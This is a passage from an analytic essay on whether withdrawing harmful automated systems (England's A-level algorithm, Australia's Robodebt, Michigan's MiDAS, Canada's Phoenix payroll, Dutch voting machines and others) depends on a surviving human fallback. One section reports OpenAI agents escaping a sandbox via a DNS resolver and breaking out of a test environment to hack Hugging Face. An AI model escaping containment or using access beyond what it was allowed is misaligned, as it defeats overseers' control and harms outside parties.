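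Teachers could have graded everyone from scratch. Even working twice as fast as they had in the spring, they would have needed a month, with disappointed students pressing them for better grades. In the spring, Ofqual had told schools to keep their judgements secret to protect teachers from that pressure. Teachers had also predicted grades for students applying to university. These predictions could have helped with admissions, but they did not cover the other A-level students or anyone taking GCSEs.

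Ministers could probably have withdrawn the algorithm even without the stored grades, perhaps by using predicted grades for university applicants and new teacher assessments for everyone else. That would have taken weeks, and some students would have missed the start of the university year. The stored grades made the withdrawal much faster and less disruptive.

The algorithm had also been used for only one set of results, and teachers assess students all the time, so their skills had no time to fade. A surviving fallback may not have mattered as much in other withdrawals.

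### Keeping evidence for the next cancellation

England now deliberately keeps a fallback for exams. In their September 2023 *Decisions*, Ofqual and the Department for Education adopted long-term arrangements for schools to gather and keep evidence of students' performance. Under Ofqual's *Guidance on collecting evidence of student performance to ensure resilience*, updated in March 2025, schools should hold one set of mock exams under exam conditions, mark them to the exam boards' standards where appropriate, and keep the papers. Where possible, they should tell students beforehand that the work could count towards a final grade. Ofqual's *What people working in schools and colleges need to know before exams* (2026), a guide for the 2027 exams, still includes planning for cancellations.

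This should be a better fallback than the one in 2020 because each grade would be based on written work. It also fits one of the lessons Taylor drew for MPs, that the public will not trust grades that students had no chance to influence in a fair test. It requires little extra work, since most schools hold mock exams anyway. But teachers cannot turn the papers into final grades until Ofqual tells them how, and Ofqual will do so only if exams do not go ahead.

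The arrangements also have a narrow scope. In 2026, the Iran war led to the cancellation of summer exams in the Gulf, disrupting the plans of thousands of pupils (Gillett, 2026, *Plans on hold for UAE teenagers facing A-Level and GCSE cancellations*). Ofqual told the exam boards that teacher-assessed grades were for events affecting the whole system, and that they could not use them for regional disruption. Even if a school had kept a full set of mock papers, the boards had no authority to award Ofqual-regulated grades from them.

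The exam board AQA found a way around this. Students who had finished enough coursework could still get an AQA grade through special consideration, the usual procedure for students who miss part of an exam. AQA arranged to transfer the others to OxfordAQA, its joint venture with Oxford University Press, whose international qualifications Ofqual does not regulate. OxfordAQA's examiners could grade students on work their schools sent in, including past papers. According to Saseendran, in *UK's OxfordAQA cancels IGCSE and A Level exams in UAE*, they could also use results students had already earned, which England's exam boards did not have in 2020.

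## Taking decisions back from the machine: Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

England could correct its A-level results within days because schools had already submitted a second set of grades. Australia and the American state of Michigan had no comparable backup when they took decisions back from automated welfare systems. Australia had used Robodebt to tell hundreds of thousands of people that they owed the government money. Michigan had used MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. After officials took over the decisions, the existing debts and accusations stood until somebody dealt with them.

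Staff who take a task back from an automated system may have three jobs. They have to stop new harm, which may take only an instruction. They may have to continue the work, at whatever rate they can manage. They also have to correct past decisions, a job that grows each day the system runs. In both Australia and Michigan, stopping was quick once somebody had decided to do it, but correction took years.

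### How averaging replaced the compliance officer

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare office. Employers tell the tax office how much they paid each person over the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt.

Officers treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023, reprinted in part by the Tasmanian Times), they reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the person to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed payment records. The department could raise a debt only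 after these checks.

The detailed records mattered because the law based each benefit payment on the person's actual income in that fortnight. Robodebt replaced those records with income averaging, which divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given and treated the result as the person's income in each one. That period was often the whole tax year, even for people who had worked only part of it.

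Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the tax year and claims no benefit, then stops work and lives on a benefit of $700 a fortnight for the second half. In this invented example, recipients can earn up to $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

| Method | Income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | Debt |
|---|---|---|
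| Actual earnings | $0 | $0 |
| Averaging | $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 | ($500 − $150) × 50% × 13 = $2,275 |

The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $2,275. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to about $2,500. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not line up.

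People could avoid a false debt by going online and proving what they had earned, sometimes as long as five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the first online version, had debts based on income averaging.

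The government planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers had reviewed in a year. At that pace, the throughput ratio of the old manual method was about 2%. Figures for the successive online versions in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews, or roughly 345,000 a year, which puts the longer-run ratio nearer 6%.

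### Stopping new harm

The department could stop Robodebt without a replacement, because a search for old debts can lapse without cutting off anyone's benefits. On 19 November 2019 the minister for government services announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on the tax data.

Reaching that decision took almost three years. By January 2017 the press was reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. Ministers defended the scheme, though the Royal Commission later concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, accepted the department's account in April 2017. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. Tribunal members set aside individual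 debts for the same reason, and the department corrected those cases but continued to average income in others.

Two court challenges in 2019 finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. Dishonesty was partly responsible for the long delay. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC 2026) found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct over the scheme. One was an official who had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

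The delay also made the later correction much larger. About 929,000 of the 1.15 million online reviews (81%) came from the two versions that ran from early 2017 onwards. An earlier decision would have been just as easy to carry out and would have left far fewer people to repay.

Michigan stopped automating fraud findings sooner. Its unemployment agency was under financial pressure after the 2008 recession, and the state's auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. MiDAS, which was meant to verify claims and catch fraud, made fraud findings automatically from October 2013 until August 2015, when staff took over.

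Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting its software, MiDAS, decide who had committed fraud, but it did not give up automation. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes MiDAS as fixed, and in 2023 the state contracted with the consultancy Deloitte for a new system.

### Carrying on by hand

After November 2019, Australian staff could still use tax data to find mismatches, but they needed other evidence before raising a debt. This was close to the method the department had used only a few years earlier.

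A manual method with a ratio of 2% or 6% would have been hopeless for air traffic control, but the low ratio mattered much less here because most of the extra cases were probably not worth pursuing. The Royal Commission thought the roughly 20,000 files that officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money. It was also unknown how many of the debts Robodebt recovered were too small to cover the cost of collecting them once people produced payslips.

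Robodebt also still needed staff. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms to deal with enquiries. Some of the labour that automation was supposed to save had moved from investigating debts to answering questions from people who did not understand their debts.

Turning off the website alone would not have stopped the false debts, because staff could produce them by hand, though more slowly, if they followed the same averaging rule. In the manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases themselves but still relied on the tax figure if the person did not respond. The government therefore had to abandon the rule as well as the software.

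### Correcting past decisions

If staff review old decisions one at a time, the work takes:

years to correct = decisions to review ÷ reviews that staff can complete in a year

A fast automated system increases the number of decisions that may need manual review without increasing the number that staff can review. In Robodebt, about 381,000 people were eventually due refunds. Even one review per person would have taken officers 19 years at their old rate of 20,000 a year.

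The government avoided this by cancelling the debts as a group. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the main claim in a class action over the money it had collected. Soon afterwards the government announced that it would refund any debt based wholly or partly on averaging if the person had repaid it, and reduce it to zero if not. Staff had to work out whether averaging had contributed to a debt and how much the person had paid, but not what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

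The refunds came to $746 million, or almost $2,000 a person. In total, the government wiped out $1.751 billion of debts, including those people had already repaid. Some people who had in fact been overpaid presumably benefited too. That was reasonable because it spared everyone else a wait, especially when the department had no sound evidence of who had been overpaid or by how much.

Michigan had a smaller backlog and reviewed cases individually. Its agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found 93% of them wrong. In 2017 staff reviewed about 28,000 more and reversed about 47.5% of them.

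The two rates differ because employees had played some part in the later group of cases. Carr gives 93% as the error rate for the whole system, but that rate applies only to the fully automated findings. If the lower rate held for all 28,000 cases in the later group, the two reviews together would have overturned about 34,000 findings, fewer than the 40,000 false accusations Carr reports.

The lower rate, still close to half, suggests that human involvement caught some mistakes, although cases that reached an employee may have differed from the others to begin with. An official who merely confirms what the software has flagged does not reliably reach the conclusion an independent investigation would, so the agency could not safely assume that findings approved by an employee were sound. A reversal also does not prove that the person was entitled to every payment, because an honest mistake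 can lead to an overpayment without being fraud.

The automated findings lasted 22 months, and the reviews were still going on in 2017, about two years after the findings stopped. The state reimbursed lost benefits, but many people spent that money on the legal costs of challenging the accusations. In January 2024, after almost nine years of litigation, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each.

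By then, reversing the original finding could not undo much of the harm. The agency had taken people's wages and tax refunds to recover money they did not owe. Some had lost their homes, gone bankrupt or spent years with a credit record too poor to pass a credit check.

### When the manual method is unlawful too

The manual process that Australia's Robodebt replaced was fairer, because officers looked for evidence of what each person had earned. But officials had often interpreted that evidence unlawfully, using a method called income apportionment.

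When a payslip covered parts of two Centrelink fortnights and did not show which days the person had worked, officials spread the income evenly over the payslip period and assigned each fortnight its share. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found in *Lessons in lawfulness* (2023) that this practice had been unlawful from at least 2003 until December 2020. The law allowed officials to spread earnings within a Centrelink fortnight, but across more than one only if the person's work and pay were regular. Later research by the social services department suggested that the practice went back to the 1990s.

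Apportionment resembles averaging but usually covers between a week and a month. Anderson also found that officials had genuinely misunderstood the law, whereas the agencies behind Robodebt knew they needed new legislation.

Anderson gives the example of a casual worker whose $1,400 payslip covered $1,120 earned in one Centrelink fortnight and $280 earned in the next. The table shows three ways to divide the money and, for each, the benefit the worker would lose under the invented rules from the student example. The last row assumes the employer paid the whole amount in the second fortnight.

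| Method | Income in fortnight 1 | Income in fortnight 2 | Total benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the worker earned it | $1,120 | $280 | $550 |
| Apportionment | $700 | $700 | $550 |
| When the worker received it | $0 | $1,400 | $625 |

Apportionment gets both fortnights wrong here, but the errors cancel out. They would not if the worker had claimed benefit in only one fortnight, or had earned less than $150 in one of them. The method could therefore hurt some people, help others and make no difference to many.

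The agencies told the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee (2025) that about 63% of the employment-income debts they sampled had relied on apportionment. Without it, roughly 35–40% of the sampled cases would have had slightly higher debts. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* puts the median affected debt at $330. These are the agencies' own figures, but they suggest that the manual method was much less harmful than Robodebt, which could attribute thousands of dollars of income to months in which a person had earned nothing.

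So the fallback was better than the automated system but still unlawful. Parliament solved the problem for new cases through a change that was not aimed at apportionment. From 7 December 2020, Centrelink counted income in the fortnight when the employer paid it, rather than when the person earned it. The payment date was easier to establish, and officials no longer needed to apportion income.

Old cases still remained in mid-2021, when Services Australia, which had replaced the Department of Human Services, stopped raising and reviewing debts for periods before the change, apart from a few priority reviews. It stopped because it could not use averaging and no longer trusted its manual method.

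By August 2023 the agency had paused 14,879 requests to review debts and 6,654 requests to explain them, and had about 87,000 other files that might become debts. Anderson reported in *Accountability in Action* (2023) that the reviews had been waiting an average of 427 days, against a target of 49, and that one person had been waiting 752 days. Anderson thought the pause reasonable while the law was unclear, since staff might otherwise have to redo their work, but criticised the agencies for having no plan to measure the errors or correct them.

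More staff would have helped only up to a point. Services Australia later hired 3,000 people, but the Department of Social Services' *Public statement regarding income apportionment* (2025) shows that most of the work on these debts was still on hold in March 2025. The agency had moved staff to other tasks while it waited for a court to rule on how to calculate them.

### Five and a half million old debts

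The court case concerned Matthew Chaplin, who received youth allowance in 2014–15 while working casually at a grocery store. He had reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, according to the submissions filed with the High Court of Australia (2026). Nobody could establish exactly when he had earned each amount. In July 2025 the Full Court of the Federal Court, by two judges to one, accepted the department's approach of counting income when it was received if there was no better evidence.

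Rudge and O'Donovan objected that this approach could let the government recover money whenever people could not prove they had been entitled to it. Robodebt's letters had put people in much the same position. But unlike averaging, this approach still requires evidence that the person received a particular sum in a particular fortnight. The High Court unanimously upheld it on 17 June 2026, the department's secretary announced (Lye, 2026, *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*).

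Even with a lawful method, the government decided that recalculating the debts was impractical. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimated that around 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and involving about 3 million people, were potentially affected. Staff would have to examine each debt manually to tell whether apportionment had affected it, and Anderson had found that many cases lacked detailed payroll records. The debts were 19 years old on average. The government concluded that recalculating them would take thousands of officials many years and pull staff away from people who needed help now.

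Anderson had suggested that the agencies consider cancelling debts on a large scale. This would have saved much of the labour, but people had already repaid about 97% of the potentially affected debts. Cancelling debts without refunds would not have helped those people, or anyone whose benefits had been too low.

Parliament instead made the old method, apportionment, lawful retrospectively. The *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which became law on 4 December 2025, validates it for income earned between July 1991 and 6 December 2020. For new decisions about that period, officials must use the fortnight in which the person earned the money if they can identify it. If they cannot, they use apportionment, or the date of receipt if they do not know the payslip period either. The Act expressly excludes Robodebt's averaging from validation, including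 the manual version from 2015.

This saved an enormous amount of work, but only by changing the law that had made the old decisions wrong. The case for it is reasonably good when the typical error was small and could go in either direction. It would be much weaker for Robodebt, where averaging created large debts with little evidence. Other governments facing a large backlog may be tempted to do the same, particularly if the people affected are poor and the individual sums are small.

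The Act also set up a compensation scheme that pays people without requiring officials to recalculate their debts. According to Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, people with debts under $200 get the full amount back, and those with larger debts get $200, $400 or $600 depending on the debt's size. People have to apply, generally by 29 January 2027, so anyone who has forgotten a small debt from 2004 may well miss out.

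Two of the government's other options would reduce future checking. It raised the threshold for waiving small accidental debts to $250, which the Department of Social Services expected to remove about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26 (*Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had also recommended restoring the six-year limit on debt recovery that Parliament repealed in 2016, so that officials would not have to search for old payslips that nobody has kept.

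Criminal convictions are harder to settle with a standard payment. In November 2023, prosecutors told Services Australia that two people were serving prison sentences in cases that involved apportionment. The compensation scheme excludes anyone found guilty of fraud over their debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warned in its *Submission Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment Technical Changes No.2 Bill 2025* (2025) that the bill did not appear to directly address remedies for people with convictions.

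## A system with no way back: Canada's Phoenix payroll

Australia could stop raising Robodebt debts at once because the pause hurt nobody, but a government cannot pause its payroll. In February 2016, Canada's federal government launched a new pay system, Phoenix, which soon began paying people the wrong amounts. The government is still using it in 2026, partly because it cut the staff who worked on the old system before finding out whether the new one worked.

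### The plan to pay everyone with fewer staff

The old software, the Regional Pay System, was about 40 years old and left much of the work to people. Around 2,000 pay advisors in 101 departments and agencies entered promotions, overtime and leave, and corrected mistakes. According to the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Phoenix Pay Problem* (2018), the department in charge of the payroll, now called Public Services and Procurement Canada, warned in 2007 that this arrangement relied on experts who would soon retire.

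In 2009 the government began two projects to modernise its payroll. One was the new software, which IBM adapted from a commercial product. The other moved the pay work of 46 departments, with 184,000 employees, to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. By early 2016 those departments had cut about 1,200 advisor posts, and the centre had 550 posts in their place, 460 of them for advisors. The other 55 departments kept their own advisors, about 800 in all. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer advisors.

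The plan depended on how many employees' pay files one advisor could handle. The files-per-advisor figures in this table come from the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), and the last column is 184,000 files divided by each figure.

| Stage | Files per advisor | Advisors needed for 184,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Before centralisation | 184 | 1,000 |
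| Planned at the centre, old software | 200 | 920 |
| Planned at the centre, Phoenix | 400 | 460 |
| Actual at the centre, July 2015 | 150 | 1,227 |

Few of the old advisors had moved to Miramichi, so many of the centre's staff were new to the job. At 150 files each, 460 advisors could handle 69,000 files, but the department had already given them 92,000. When Phoenix arrived, the department doubled their load to 184,000 without first making sure they could handle the existing one. The plan could work only if Phoenix made each advisor about 2.7 times as productive.

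Dividing 184,000 employees by the 1,200 posts gives 153 files each, well below the Auditor General's average of 184, perhaps because some posts were vacant. If so, the centre's staff were about as productive as the advisors they replaced, but there were far too few of them.

### A contingency plan that kept Phoenix running

By January 2016, officials were using the shortage of staff as a reason to go ahead with Phoenix. They told a meeting of more than 30 senior civil servants that if they delayed it, they might not have enough money or pay advisors to keep the old system running. Fourteen departments had just raised serious concerns, including failed tests and the centre's slow, inaccurate work. The officials replied that they had solved these problems or had procedures to deal with them.

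On 11 February the consultancy Gartner, which the government had hired to check whether departments were ready, recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay. It also recommended running the old and new systems in parallel, in case anything went wrong with Phoenix. The executives in charge of Phoenix did not consider this advice before the launch. Parallel running would probably have meant entering many changes twice, and the centre was already struggling to keep up with data entry.

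The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch on 24 February and never tested it. The plan mostly covered a complete breakdown of Phoenix. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep operating while staff dealt with the problem, but the plan did not explain how they would do this or who would be responsible.

Marie Lemay, who became the department's most senior official that April, later told a House of Commons committee that people had mainly worried about the transfer of data. If the transfer had failed for the first 34 departments, the other 67 would have stayed on the old system. It worked, so the 67 moved to Phoenix on 21 April. Nobody had planned for a shortage of advisors to handle promotions, overtime and other changes.

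A longer gap between the two groups might have exposed this problem. The executives had cut the gap from seven months to two in order to save money and time. Extra pay such as overtime had often taken eight to twelve weeks to arrive under the old system, so after two months many employees in the first group would not yet have known anything was wrong. Nick Whalen, an MP, pointed this out when Lemay appeared before the Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (2016) in July.

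Officials had been watching the number of complaints, and in May they told the minister that only 77 were unresolved. But the centre's records showed that pending pay requests had risen from 95,589 at the end of January to 206,223 at the end of April.

### The harm by mid-2017

By 30 June 2017 the centre had a backlog of about 494,500 requests, and nearly 49,000 employees had waited more than a year, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). Across the government, more than $520 million in pay errors remained uncorrected. The government owed $228 million to 51,000 people it had underpaid, while 59,000 people it had overpaid owed it $295 million. In a sample of employees, the share with an error in their paycheque rose from 30% in April 2016 to 51% a year later.

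Most people still received their regular pay through Phoenix. On one payday in July 2016, the government paid more than 294,000 people, while several hundred had recently reported getting no pay. Switching Phoenix off without a replacement would have harmed far more people than it helped.

Departments did have a small manual fallback for employees who were not paid at all. They could issue an emergency payment, usually within a day or two. But this was only an advance, and somebody still had to work out the correct pay and recover the money later.

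### Was there really "no going back"?

Judy Foote, the minister responsible, told MPs in September 2016 that she had asked whether the government could return to the old system. She was told "there was no going back" because 700 advisors had gone and systems had changed (Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Evidence*, 2016). Officials had also told her that they could not run two systems at once. Scott Brison, who headed the Treasury Board, went further and said, "We did not have a legacy system" (openparliament.ca, 2017). Both ministers had a political reason to say this, since the previous government had decided on the cuts.

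For the eight weeks between the two launches, the old system was still paying employees in 67 departments. Lemay told MPs in July 2016 that it would have been "really difficult" to stop after the first launch, because staff were working with two systems and employees were moving between departments that used different ones. Those difficulties are a good reason to avoid running both systems for long, but they do not make doing so impossible.

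The more serious obstacle was staff. Lemay told another House of Commons committee in 2018 that by the end of April 2016 departments had no money left to keep the advisors who were due to leave. To delay further, they would have had to ask for funding for the next year. The government paid about $22 billion a year in wages, so it could presumably have found the money.

After April, going back to the old system became much harder. Lemay said it remained only for some data and could not handle transactions, though it is unclear when officials turned off the rest. To revive the system, the government would have had to rehire advisors and probably re-enter every appointment, promotion and departure since the launch.

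Foote's answer was largely true by September, but it was a poor excuse for the April decision. Erin Weir, an opposition MP, objected at the time that the government could have slowed down and kept the old system for the departments still using it.

Organisations that had not yet moved to Phoenix could still keep their existing pay systems. The armed forces, which had their own payroll, cancelled a plan to join Phoenix in June 2016 and upgraded their existing software, according to a defence official's testimony (openparliament.ca, 2017). Statistics Canada kept its existing pay system for the temporary staff it hired for the 2016 census.

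### Too few staff or bad software?

The backlog at Miramichi more than doubled in the year to January 2016, from 41,774 requests to 95,589, while the centre was still using the software that Phoenix later replaced. The shortage of trained staff was therefore enough to cause a backlog by itself.

The centre's lack of capacity may also explain much of the backlog that built up after Phoenix launched. Before the launch, the centre had 23,000 more files than it could handle. Afterwards, if each advisor still handled 150 files, the excess would have been 115,000, five times as many. The backlog grew by about 4,500 requests a month in the year before Phoenix and by about 23,500 a month from the launch until June 2017, also roughly five times as fast.

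This close match is partly luck. The department had added more than 200 temporary staff by autumn 2016, which should have slowed the growth, and Phoenix automated some of the work. But the software's faults made the advisors slower.

In 2012, IBM said Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. To stay within the budget, the executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions. One of these was the automatic calculation of retroactive pay, which people often need after temporarily doing a more senior job. About a quarter of the outstanding requests concerned pay for such temporary roles. Advisors were also locked out of parts of Phoenix for about five of every ten working days, because entering some kinds of data while it was calculating pay caused errors.

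The departments that kept their advisors used the same software as those that lost them. Lemay said in 2018 that about 20% of the queued requests at departments with advisors were more than 30 days old, compared with 70% at the others. The gap is large, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Keeping advisors probably meant that somebody corrected errors sooner, but it did not make Phoenix accurate. The Auditor General of Canada found that paycheque errors had increased across all departments.

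The duty to pay wages made both problems worse. The government could not stop taking new cases while it trained staff and repaired the software, as it could have with less urgent work. New requests kept arriving, and the centre processed more than it received in only two of the months between the launch and June 2017.

### Was it simply a badly managed project?

The Auditor General of Canada called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". The executives cancelled a pilot in June 2015 because the software had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. They never tested the system as a whole. Auditors reviewed 111 of the 984 functions the department had said it needed at launch and found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. A week before the launch, the executives told the department's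 top official that everything was ready.

Phoenix would almost certainly have gone badly even with all 1,200 advisors in place. Experienced staff could have worked around some missing functions, but the software would still have been unreliable and, on some days, unusable. Management decisions also explain the loss of the advisors, whose posts were cut before anyone tested the system meant to replace them.

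Besides poor management, the loss of the old advisors helps explain why the government had to keep Phoenix once it had failed. If they had still been at work, the government could have left 67 departments on the old system and perhaps moved the first 34 back. Instead, it had to keep using Phoenix while it built up a new workforce.

The health department in Queensland, Australia, had a similar payroll failure. Queensland had kept its pay staff and quickly added more, and Kelly McCauley, a Canadian MP, told colleagues that it had stabilised pay within about four months. But paying one state department is a much smaller job than paying the whole Canadian government, and Queensland also had stronger leadership of the repair. Queensland kept the faulty software, so having the old staff may help an employer repair a bad system without leading it to abandon it.

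Canada had to rebuild its staff while the backlog was growing. Former advisors were hard to recruit, and new ones needed training. By mid-2018 the department had hired almost 1,000 people, and the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance put the government's unplanned spending at about $2.2 billion. That equals more than 31 years of the savings the two projects had promised.

### Leaving Phoenix by 2031

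Ten years after the launch, the centre is still catching up. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) found a backlog of more than 233,000 transactions as of 30 September 2025, affecting over 133,000 employees. About two-thirds of these transactions were more than a year old.

The department reports a smaller backlog because it excludes some transactions and some of the waiting time. *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a Public Services and Procurement Canada briefing for MPs, reports that late transactions, as the department counts them, fell from about 186,000 in late September 2025 to 132,000 in late March 2026. It also puts pay accuracy at 98.4%. Yet the Auditor General reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic pay or their pay for a temporary role during 2024–25. Both figures could be right, because even a low error rate on each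 payday can affect many people over a year.

In May 2025 the government confirmed that it would replace Phoenix with another automated system, Dayforce. It expects the first three organisations to move in 2027–28, starting with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. In January 2026 the department brought forward the deadline for moving everyone from 2034 to 31 March 2031, 15 years after Phoenix was launched. Its preliminary cost estimate is more than $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the transition. The project will also replace more than 30 personnel systems, so only part of that cost is for replacing Phoenix.

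This time, the government plans to run both pay systems until every department has moved. In 2016, it ran the old and new systems together for only eight weeks. If Dayforce goes wrong for the first departments to use it, the others should be able to stay on Phoenix, but departments that have already moved may not be able to return. When the government moved Phoenix to a new database in October 2024, it could not go back to the old one, according to the Government of Canada's *Final Assurance Report Audit of Payroll Validation*, although its testing included payroll checks.

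The department chose the earlier deadline partly to limit the cost and complexity of running two systems. The Auditor General of Canada warned that this may leave less time to test Dayforce, train staff and clear the backlog. Any remaining pay errors could then move into the new system with the employees' records.

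## Is a surviving fallback necessary, sufficient or only helpful?

Canada kept a payroll system that plainly did not work, while England dropped its grading algorithm in four days. An obvious explanation is that England still had another way to do the job and Canada did not. Premise 1 of the fallback reply generalizes this explanation to the claim that withdrawals relied on surviving human capacity. But "relied on" could mean that withdrawal was impossible without that capacity, or only that the capacity helped, and the difference matters a great deal if human capacity is going to shrink.

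If a surviving fallback is necessary, nobody ever withdraws a system without one. If it is sufficient, people withdraw every harmful system that still has one. It could also be an enabling condition, which makes withdrawal easier, quicker or more likely but is not required and does not guarantee it. One counterexample can refute the claim that a fallback is necessary or sufficient, but showing that it helps requires comparing similar cases.

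| | People withdrew the system | People kept the system |
|---|---|---|
| **A fallback survived** | A-level algorithm (2020); MiDAS's automatic fraud findings (2015); Robodebt (November 2019); Amazon's hiring tool (by early 2017); Dutch voting machines (2006–2008) | Robodebt (January 2017 to November 2019); Dutch voting machines (before 2006) |
| **Little or no fallback survived** | Irish health service computers (2021, temporarily); OpenAI's most capable models (2026, temporarily) | Phoenix (from April 2016) |

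Some automated systems with a fallback have been switched off and others have not, and the same is true of systems without one, so a fallback is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. In the Robodebt case, a fallback was not sufficient, since Australian officials could have returned to their old method almost three years earlier than they did. The fallback had not improved in the meantime, but court cases had put the government under pressure.

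### Functions that can lapse

The withdrawals without a fallback are a bigger problem for premise 1, but some are easy to explain because the task could stop for a time without serious harm, so nobody needed to be able to do it by hand. Other tasks, such as paying wages or guiding aircraft, must continue because stopping them does serious harm.

OpenAI stopped work of the first kind in September 2026. It was training an AI agent to search for information in an offline copy of the web. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that on 20 September the agent found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped letting those models use tools, according to IANS's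 *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October after adding safeguards, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Only the halt to internal use was strictly a withdrawal, since training a model creates a system and is not a task that people used to do. Nobody could have done the training by hand, but no manual fallback was needed, because a model that arrives 11 days late may reduce a company's lead over competitors but does not leave anyone unpaid or stranded.

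OpenAI could also stop some of its work and continue the rest. It had paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Switching off products that customers depend on would have been a much harder test of whether the company could do without its models.

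Agencies can usually stop choosing whom to investigate for fraud, too. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to flag possibly fraudulent applications for childcare benefit, and the program treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Parents needed the benefit to continue, but officials could pay it without risk scores, so they could drop the program even if no one could pick out suspicious applications unaided.

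As with Robodebt, stopping the program did not repair the damage. Frimpong cites a parliamentary inquiry that found the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, often making them repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but according to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

Amazon also dropped its hiring tool without needing a replacement, even though it had to keep hiring. Its workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and late 2018. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars, and by 2015 Amazon had realised that it marked down women who applied for technical jobs. Engineers stopped it from penalising particular words, such as "women's", but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs,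 and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) cites people familiar with the project who said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. On either account, Amazon had delegated so little of the job that recruiters were still choosing whom to hire, which kept the manual fallback in daily use.

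Ireland's health service is a more serious counterexample, because hospital care must continue. Its managers switched off their computers during the 2021 ransomware attack because they judged that leaving them on would be worse. So people can switch off an essential system without an adequate fallback if they are willing to accept the harm, though the managers could hardly have left the computers off permanently.

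The two kinds of function differ partly in how long they can stop, since almost any task can stop briefly. Air traffic controllers at Swanwick had four hours of stored flight data, and a payroll office has until the next payday. A debt-collection programme can stop for years. Elections are unusual because officials must count the votes on time but may not have to count again for a year or more. A government that gives up its voting machines between elections therefore has months to prepare another method.

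### How the Netherlands went back to paper ballots

Voting is the closest case here to a natural experiment, in which similar groups face different conditions without a researcher arranging it. Many places do much the same job, some with machines and some by hand, and several have tried to switch back to doing it by hand.

The Netherlands had relied on voting machines the longest. Dutch law had allowed them since 1965, and the government promoted electronic ones from 1994. Municipalities liked having quick results and fewer polling stations. By 2006 adoption was nearly complete, according to the OSET Institute, an American group that works on voting technology. The most common machines, made by the Dutch company Nedap, kept no paper record of each vote, so nobody could check the result independently.

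*Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) is the main account of what followed. Jacobs was also a member of one of the official commissions that reviewed the machines. Critics had complained since about 2000 that the software was secret and the results impossible to verify. After Ireland judged its own Nedap machines unfit for elections, Dutch politicians began asking questions too, but the government replied that everything was fine. The availability of paper voting throughout this period made no difference.

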